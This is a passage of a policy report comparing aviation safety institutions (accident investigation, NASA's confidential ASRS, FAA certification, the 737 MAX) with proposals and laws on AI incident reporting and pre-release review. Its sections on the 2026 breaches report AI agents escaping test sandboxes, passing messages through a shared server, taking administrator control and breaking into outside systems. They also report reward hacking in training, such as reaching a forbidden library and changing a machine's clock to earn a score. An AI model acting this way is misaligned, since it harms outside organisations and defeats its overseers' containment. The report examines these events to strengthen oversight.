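METR found no specific evidence that the model lied, but admits it might not have noticed. The NTSB excludes the parties from its analysis, whereas METR had little choice but to use a version of a system under investigation. A model from another developer would have reduced the conflict of interest, but would also have exposed OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system, unless METR had run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises.

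### Organisational causes

Investigators can explain much of the breach without determining what went on inside the model, and OpenAI's report contains most of the facts they need. Around 26 May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the shared server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

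The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that a person or agent had administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet through the new server. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board, although other staff had known about it for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

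The pattern resembles the FAA's failure to act before the Washington collision. From these facts alone, an investigator using the NTSB's approach could propose that the probable cause was OpenAI's decision to resume testing on a shared server after agents had taken over the previous one, without reliable isolation or monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Contributing factors might include the impossible tasks and the very long running times that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

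That is only an illustration, and evidence could overturn it. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, who approved the restart, or whether a deadline influenced either decision. An NTSB team would have interviewed the people involved. METR's agreement ruled out such questions, so the reviewers spent their six days on the agents. The causes that an ordinary accident investigator could most easily have established were left to OpenAI to investigate, although it was responsible for them.

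### Causes inside the model

OpenAI also looked for causes in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process makes behaviour that scored well more likely. OpenAI found that some of the rewarded behaviour was cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library it was not allowed to see. It exploited a weakness in the exercise to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular time, through a website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

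After reviewing training records, OpenAI reported that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this came from legitimate training that taught agents to collaborate through an approved tool.

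This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI probably has better evidence for it than anyone outside could assemble. But that evidence is mainly that trends rose together during training. To show that the rewards caused the behaviour, OpenAI would need to train a model without them and compare how it behaved. Its report describes no such experiment. Outside reviewers could not test the explanation either, because METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

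OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's commercial products. The company calls the results preliminary. They suggest that the setting matters a great deal, which strengthens the case for organisational causes. They do not show that the underlying tendency has gone, because a model might behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another.

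The NTSB cannot look inside a pilot's mind, so it infers why a pilot acted from recordings, training records and working conditions, and often directs its recommendations to the organisation. An AI investigator could do the same and leave the model's inner workings to researchers. One reason to examine the model as well is that a tendency acquired in training, unlike one pilot's mistake, can spread to other models. Better isolation would prevent a repeat if the shared server was the main cause, but if training was, other models trained in similar ways may show the same tendency in settings where nobody has built a sandbox. The episode fits either explanation, because the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face but had keys left behind by earlier agents.

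Some of the evidence that could distinguish between the two still exists. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and OpenAI has moved the affected family of checkpoints into restricted storage. An investigator with access could run copies from different stages on the same impossible tasks many times, to see when the behaviour appeared and what had changed in training just before. So far, only OpenAI can decide whether anyone runs these tests.

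## Confidential and mandatory incident reporting

Anthropic's models entered outside organisations' systems in April 2026, and a Google model did so in May. The public heard about these incidents only after the similar Hugging Face breach in July, so other developers had little chance to learn from them.

Aviation had the same problem in 1974. On 1 December that year, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. NTSB investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling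 pilots at other airlines.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975 but soon decided not to handle the reports itself. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would make people less likely to trust the programme. A pilot who had flown at the wrong altitude would be unlikely to report it to the agency that could suspend his certificate. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA, which doesn't regulate or punish pilots, would receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

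Anyone may file a report, including passengers, but most come from aviation workers. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Flight attendants sent 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent between 200 and 300. Reports often describe the same event, for example when a pilot and a controller both file, and NASA combines these into one record.

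Each ASRS form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and sort it by urgency. NASA needs the reporter's name so that an analyst can telephone to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date of receipt, and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else that might identify the reporter or the other people involved, and NASA destroys the original report.

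The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports, and NASA has promised not to hand them over. The circular that sets out these terms, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. That is the FAA's own account, but pilots would presumably have stopped reporting if names had leaked.

### Limited protection from penalties

Although confidentiality keeps the FAA from learning about a violation through NASA, the FAA may learn about it another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft stray. It can then open an enforcement case, but it can't use the ASRS report as evidence, and the pilot can produce the stamped strip to show that he filed one.

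The FAA may still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his certificate if the violation was inadvertent and he filed the report within 10 days of the event, or of the date when he should have known about it. He must also have had no violation found in an FAA enforcement action in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.

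Some reports also lose confidentiality. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore gives the most protection to people who made an honest mistake that hurt nobody, and there would often be no other record of such a mistake.

The waiver works because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. Nobody licenses AI engineers, and no federal agency can fine a frontier developer for a badly isolated test, so an "ASRS for AI" would have no comparable penalty to waive. An engineer is more likely to fear being dismissed, exposing the company to a lawsuit or breaching a confidentiality agreement. A reporting system for AI would have to protect people against those risks instead.

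### From a report to an alert

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. Most lead to no specific result. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, the notes to one of the agency's databases, fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the ASRS database. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

When a report describes a correctable hazard, the analysts send an alert to the organisation responsible, without naming the reporter. Urgent cases go out as alert bulletins and the others as notices for information. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports received, and 13 of them concerned airports.

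The faults are often small. In 2023 one notice reported that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for aircraft to circle while holding at a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. After another notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement that crews could mistake for a taxiway in bad weather. Accident investigators would not have looked at either problem, because neither had caused an accident.

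NASA also says the reports contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule that bars pilots from non-essential conversation during critical stages of flight. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, because people choose whether to file, and the protection from penalties gives some of them an extra reason to do so. A rise in reports of one kind may mean that the hazard is growing or that a union has reminded its members about the form. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, part of an online aviation safety reference, advises caution about statistics based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

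An alert cannot make anyone act, either, and the FAA's inaction before the Washington collision shows how long a known hazard can persist.

### What operators must report

Filing a report with NASA's ASRS doesn't replace mandatory reporting to the NTSB. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires the operator, usually the airline, to send the NTSB a notice identifying the aircraft and the pilot in command. After an accident, the operator must also send a written report within 10 days, with a statement from each crew member who is able to write one.

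The rule also covers some events in which nobody was hurt. It defines an incident broadly, as an occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", but requires notification only for a specific list of events. An airline must tell the NTSB if a fire breaks out in flight, if more than half of the cockpit displays go blank or if one of its aircraft lands on a taxiway. It must also report when a pilot on an instrument flight plan has to obey a collision warning to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Whether one of these events happened is usually easy to establish, so the airline does not have to estimate how bad it might have been.

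A mandatory notice and a voluntary report can describe the same near miss. If a jet lands on a taxiway, the airline's notice records the landing, while the pilot's confidential report to NASA may explain that the lights were confusing or that he was tired. He would be less willing to say so in a document with his name on it.

### A catalogue without witnesses

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that McGregor introduced in 2020, has the same purpose as the ASRS but collects press articles. Members of the public submit the articles, and editors, many of them volunteers, check and index them. Several articles may describe one incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives the database's size by September 2023 as 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. These include a chatbot that an eating disorders charity withdrew after it reportedly gave harmful dietary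 advice, and a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.

An ASRS analyst can telephone the pilot who filed a report, but the database has no investigators, and its editors have only what journalists wrote. It therefore cannot list events that never reached the press, including most near misses inside AI companies, which are the closest counterpart to the reports pilots send to NASA. The database is useful for showing what kinds of harm the public has already noticed.

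A second volunteer catalogue, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. It categorizes harms differently from the AI Incident Database, so researchers can't easily compare entries in the two.

### Proposals for a reporting system

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed that the United States combine three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and watchdog groups could report what they saw. All reports would go to an independent outside body, and one federal framework would set minimum data requirements.

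Dixon and Frase base their argument on what happened when other industries relied on one or two reporting channels. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced records that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the government had moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. The case for combining the channels is persuasive, since each would catch incidents the others miss. Dixon and Frase left the hardest question, which events companies must report, to a later paper.

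Croxton and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed only a voluntary channel. Their AI Incident Reporting Hub would take reports from companies, researchers and the public. They would place it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, because NIST, like NASA in aviation, works closely with companies and has no power to punish them. People filing reports could give their names only to the hub's staff. The forms would ask for as little information as possible, so that a company could report a failure without disclosing how its model works. As an incentive, contributors might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

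Because NIST has no penalties to waive, Croxton and colleagues turned to whistleblower law to protect employees. Under their proposal, companies could not stop staff from reporting an incident or retaliate against those who do. This is probably the right substitute, but it is weaker than the ASRS bargain because an engineer who loses her job has to prove that reporting was the reason, while a pilot only needs the stamped strip that shows a report was filed.

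*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that any designer must make. These include who sends and receives the reports, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. Calling for an "ASRS for AI" settles some of these choices, such as anonymity and a recipient that doesn't regulate, but not what counts as an incident. Aviation never had to define that as precisely for its voluntary system because pilots already knew what an unsafe flight looked like.

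Congress has considered a version of the voluntary approach. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina offered in June, would have NIST run a programme for reporting flaws in AI systems and set up a national database of those flaws. A university or research institute could maintain the database instead of NIST.

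The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, written or implied. The definition requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm. A sandbox with an unnoticed route to the internet would qualify before any agent had used it. This is the broadest definition among the proposals and the closest in spirit to the ASRS.

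The bill's provisions on incidents are much more tentative. NIST would convene experts to "consider the development of a process" for tracking them and to assess whether tracking would be worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress. NIST would also consider how to share reports and when to publish them, but the bill doesn't guarantee confidentiality or protect people who report incidents from retaliation. Without these protections, the database might attract reports from outside security researchers, who often want credit for what they find, but few from the developers' own employees.

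### The laws on AI incidents

Some governments have made incident reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so.

| | Aviation | California | New York | European Union |
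|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Accidents and a list of serious incidents, many of them harmless | Critical safety incidents, nearly all involving harm | Largely follows California | Serious incidents involving harm |
| Deadline | Immediately | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Who receives it | NTSB | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

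*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the California law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is injured or killed. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, under the narrow conditions described earlier.

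Legislators narrowed the list through amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm". That limit excludes much of what the ASRS was built to collect. An aviation rule with the same limit would have required a report of the TWA crash but not of the near miss six weeks before it.

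The EU's definition also depends on harm. Under the Act, a serious incident is an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. Because the code names cybersecurity breaches, it fits the events of 2026 better than the American laws do.

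California's reports are exempt from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. EU officials must also protect trade secrets in what they receive. This approach keeps identities private, as the ASRS does, but NASA also publishes anonymised accounts of individual events, from which pilots can learn what went wrong, while engineers would learn very little from a yearly total.

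The California law also does not require the Office of Emergency Services to warn other developers. The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list companies running similar tests as recipients.

### Three breaches and their deadlines

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests that dated back to April. In September, it was confirmed that a Google model had got into three companies in May, and the public learned that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. Each event was disclosed at least ten weeks after it happened.

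The effect of a deadline is easiest to work out for the Medicare portal, because the exact date of the access is public. Suppose OpenAI had noticed the access that day.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Would the event have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice, as in aviation | 18 June | Yes, if the list included unauthorised access to outside systems |
| New York, had the law been in force | 21 June | Probably not, without an injury |
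| EU code of practice | 23 June | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | 3 July | Probably not, without an injury |
| H.R. 9333, if enacted | None | Yes, but nobody would have had to report it |

Every deadline in the table falls before 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would also have passed before then in the other two cases. It would have run out in mid-May for Anthropic, if the company had noticed its breaches by the end of April, and by mid-June for Google. Halving the deadlines would not bring any of these events to a regulator's attention, because the definitions exclude them.

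In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI breach either, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. The European code might have covered the three earlier breaches, but it is unclear how serious a breach must be to count, or how far the reporting duty extends to a model its developer is still testing.

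A further difficulty is that California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. An airline knows at once that its aircraft has crashed, but OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to establish that its own agents were responsible. A company that doesn't monitor its tests may never discover an incident, and the law would then not require it to report one. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI urged the state to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This rule would probably cover the Anthropic and Google cases, and perhaps the Medicare one, depending on what the agent saw. The request as Engadget quotes it concerns monitoring, so a duty to report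 would have to be added.

Even a perfect report to California in May would not have reached the people who most needed it. The public would have seen it only as part of an anonymised total in January 2027, months after the companies themselves disclosed what had happened. An ASRS-style alert could have reached every frontier developer within days, with an explanation of how the agents got out but not whose they were. It might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the shared server since late May and let testing continue, and they might have done the same after an outside warning. But the warning would have given the on-call staff a reason to take the June alert more seriously.

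### Defining an AI incident

Critics of reporting laws point out that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The two volunteer catalogues classify harm differently, and H.R. 9333 would have NIST define nine terms, from "hazards" to "catastrophes", before it collected much data. A company facing a penalty of up to $1 million needs to know what the law covers.

Aviation never settled the definition of "incident" either. Its mandatory reporting system works because the duty to report applies to a list of specific events. A list for AI could begin with a model gaining access to a computer outside its test environment without permission, an agent obtaining credentials that nobody gave it, and an agent altering its own logs. Engineers could check each of these against records without guessing how much harm might have followed. Such a list would have covered the 2026 breaches. Ortega's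 proposal, which ties incidents to the claims a developer has already made about its model, reaches a similar result but depends on how well the company wrote those claims.

A list goes out of date, however. The NTSB's list has changed only a few times since 1988, which suits aircraft. New kinds of AI failure appear much faster, so an agency would need the power to add to the list without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 doesn't give any agency this power. It has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

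### Witnesses, secrets and lawsuits

A bad landing has several witnesses, some of whom work for different employers, but a test inside an AI company may have only the team that ran it as witnesses. If five people knew that a model had escaped its test environment, removing the reporter's name would do little to hide their identity from a manager who read the report. Outsiders might also guess the company, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A reporting system for AI would have to remove more detail than NASA does. It could also wait to publish until several companies had reported similar problems, though this would delay warnings.

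SB 53 could also encourage more witnesses to report. Contractors and outside evaluators often see tests closely, but the California Assembly's amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections. Covered employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also lets members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services. Victims of a breach could use that channel, since they may know about the breach before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

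Companies also worry about trade secrets, legitimately so for model weights or training methods, but other developers seldom need those details to learn from an incident. The sentence "Agents can use a shared software server to pass messages" would have been enough to make another developer inspect its own test environment. The ASRS notice about the mismatched charts was useful without any information about the flight that prompted it.

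Liability is harder to deal with. SB 53 keeps reports away from public records requests, but nothing in its reporting section keeps them out of court. A frank report may be used as evidence against the developer that filed it, so the developer's lawyers will draft the report and leave out as much as they can. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an incomplete report can still be accurate.

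An FAA rule bars the agency from using an ASRS report against the pilot but lets it act on the same violation if it learns of it from another source. Congress or a state could similarly bar the use of AI incident reports as evidence in regulatory cases and damages suits, while leaving the logs and the facts open to regulators and victims. The FAA's bar does not cover information about crimes or accidents. An AI rule could keep the exception for crimes, but an exception for accidents would remove the protection in most cases where a victim might sue.

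### Too many reports

A low reporting threshold could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. AI systems make mistakes constantly, and a developer running tens of thousands of agents could generate more alerts in a day than a small office could read in a year.

The ASRS shows that a large volume of reports is manageable if most need only a quick look. It averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 in 2023. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed the 2023 surge as a sign that people in aviation were taking part. The system issued 243 alerts that year, 52 percent more than in 2020, so analysts were still finding hazards despite the extra reports. That comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the pandemic had cut flying in 2020.

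Unlike an automated alert, each ASRS report exists because a person decided it was worth writing. An AI reporting system could keep that filter by accepting reports from engineers and leaving automated alerts with developers, who would report only those that matched the list of events that must be reported. Dixon and Frase suggest collecting some data automatically, which could help investigators reconstruct an event but would be a poor way to decide which events deserve attention.

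Someone must still recognise the one report in several hundred that matters. NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience as pilots, controllers and mechanics. They can tell from a few paragraphs whether a confusing taxiway is a nuisance or could lead to a collision. An AI hub would need people who could make the same judgement about an agent's logs, and the budget that Croxton and colleagues suggest might not pay for many of them.

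## Certification before release

Accident investigations and incident reports help people learn from events that have already happened. Certification comes earlier, because no airline can put a new design into service until the FAA has approved it. Several members of Congress want a similar requirement for AI models. The FAA has no test that proves an aircraft safe, although the phrase "an FAA for AI" suggests that it does. Its engineers combine testing and calculation with rules about how manufacturers work, and they correct mistakes after aircraft enter service.

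### What the FAA approves

A manufacturer usually needs five to nine years to get a type certificate for a new aircraft. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and what evidence will show compliance, then works through calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. The certificate holds only within stated limits, such as those on weight, speed, altitude and centre of gravity. Pilots must stay within these limits, known as the operating envelope, so engineers can list the conditions the aircraft will meet and test it at the extremes.

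Manufacturers also work out what could fail and how bad the result would be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular on the safety rule for aircraft systems, sorts failures into classes by their effect and explains how to calculate a failure's probability per flight hour. Failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
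| Major | Smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

European regulators use nearly the same scale. According to a summary by the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type.

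The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It divides that goal by 100, the number of possible failures it assumes could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft. The 100 is not based on a count, but dividing by it gives the designers of every component a number to meet. Because the target applies to each possible failure, an aircraft that only just met it could still have a fatal systems accident every 10 million hours.

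### Why testing cannot prove the target

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its probability of running for T hours without failing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. If testers see no failures in T hours, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. Setting e<sup>−λT</sup> equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/T.

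To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so the test would take about 340 years. If the system failed once during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours, or 540 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to aircraft software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined the ways engineers hoped to avoid such long tests. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find bugs as a program matures, but this still required far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. That works only if the versions fail independently, and they found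 no good way to establish that they do. Programmers working from the same specification may make mistakes at the same difficult point.

### What fills the gap

Engineers achieve very low failure rates in hardware largely by combining parts that they can test. Suppose a pump has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. Testers can demonstrate that rate with 300,000 hours of running, which takes 35 pumps about a year. If an aircraft has two such pumps and needs only one, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, provided that nothing can disable them together. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier edition of the circular, told designers that no single failure should prevent safe flight and landing, and that they also had to consider further failures on the same flight. It warned that a single protective technique was seldom adequate.

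Copying software does not help in the same way, because three computers running the same program will make the same mistake. For software, the FAA relies on evidence about how the manufacturer wrote and checked the program. The main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, set by the harm a software fault could do, and the strictest, Level A, has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace the code back to the requirements, so that reviewers can spot code that serves no stated purpose. Someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

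Meeting these objectives does not give an estimate of how often the software will fail. Regulators accept the software because they judge that a program written and checked this carefully is unlikely to contain a dangerous fault. The safety record of airliners supports that judgement, though nobody could have proved it in advance.

The FAA continues to oversee a design after first certifying it. A manufacturer that changes a design must show that the new version still complies, and the FAA treats a major change more strictly than a minor one. Reviewers can concentrate on the changed parts and whatever those parts affect, since the rest of the aircraft has already passed. An extensive redesign requires a new certificate. If a certified design turns out to have a dangerous fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive.

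### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. Boeing received its first 737 certificate in 1967, and the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The new version had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

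In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and needed two signals, a steep nose angle and a high load on the aircraft. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also dropped the load signal, so a fault in one nose-angle sensor could trigger MCAS.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. That rating let the design depend on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design. Boeing employees did much of the assessment on the FAA's behalf, under a programme that lets manufacturers do certification work. Some FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful,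 but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers did not.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to respond but left the software in place. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had already done so. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 with software that compared two sensors and acted only once per event.

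Nobody applied the billion-hour target to MCAS, so it played little part in this failure. The important decision was Boeing's earlier choice of a hazard class, which it kept after making the software far more powerful. Any AI rule that requires a new review after a "substantial" change will depend on a similar decision, and the developer will usually be best placed to make it. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 but kept the practice because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all the work itself.

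### Licensing proposals for AI

Licensing entered the American debate with Altman's testimony in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most capable models. A December 2024 bill, catalogued in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the release of risky ones, but it lapsed. A 2025 Senate bill would forbid deploying an advanced system without first giving the government details of its training and design, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

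*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international form of certification. It draws on ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, which audits governments instead of airlines. A new international body would certify that a country's regulators enforce agreed AI standards. Other countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

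The FAA applies similar pressure in aviation. If it finds that a foreign regulator falls short of ICAO standards, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. A country that wants more flights therefore has a reason to improve its oversight. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, the international body would not have to judge individual models, but each national regulator would still have to decide what a safe model is.

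### Pre-release review in 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of AI models. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

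Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order's framework as voluntary in form but still the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The government also has stronger tools outside the order. In the same month, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). So officials can already take a model off the market, but AI developers, unlike aircraft manufacturers, have no published standard to design to.

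The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

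The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. In aviation, an aircraft without a certificate cannot fly, however long the FAA takes. The deadline protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was too busy to finish its review in time.

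Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that appeared two days after the executive order (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would license private auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. AI safety advocates, labour groups and Democrats immediately criticised the suspension, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

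In July the two lawmakers introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. It would keep the licensed auditors but require them only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| | Who reviews | What they examine | Repeat reviews | Effect on release |
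|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies, with an NSA benchmark | Advanced cyber capabilities | Not specified | None |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | After each substantial modification | Developer generally waits and implements recommendations |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed auditors | The developer's safety framework and compliance with it | Every six months, with extra audits if needed | No approval needed |
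| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | The developer's framework, governance and safeguards | At least every six months | No approval needed, but emergency orders possible |

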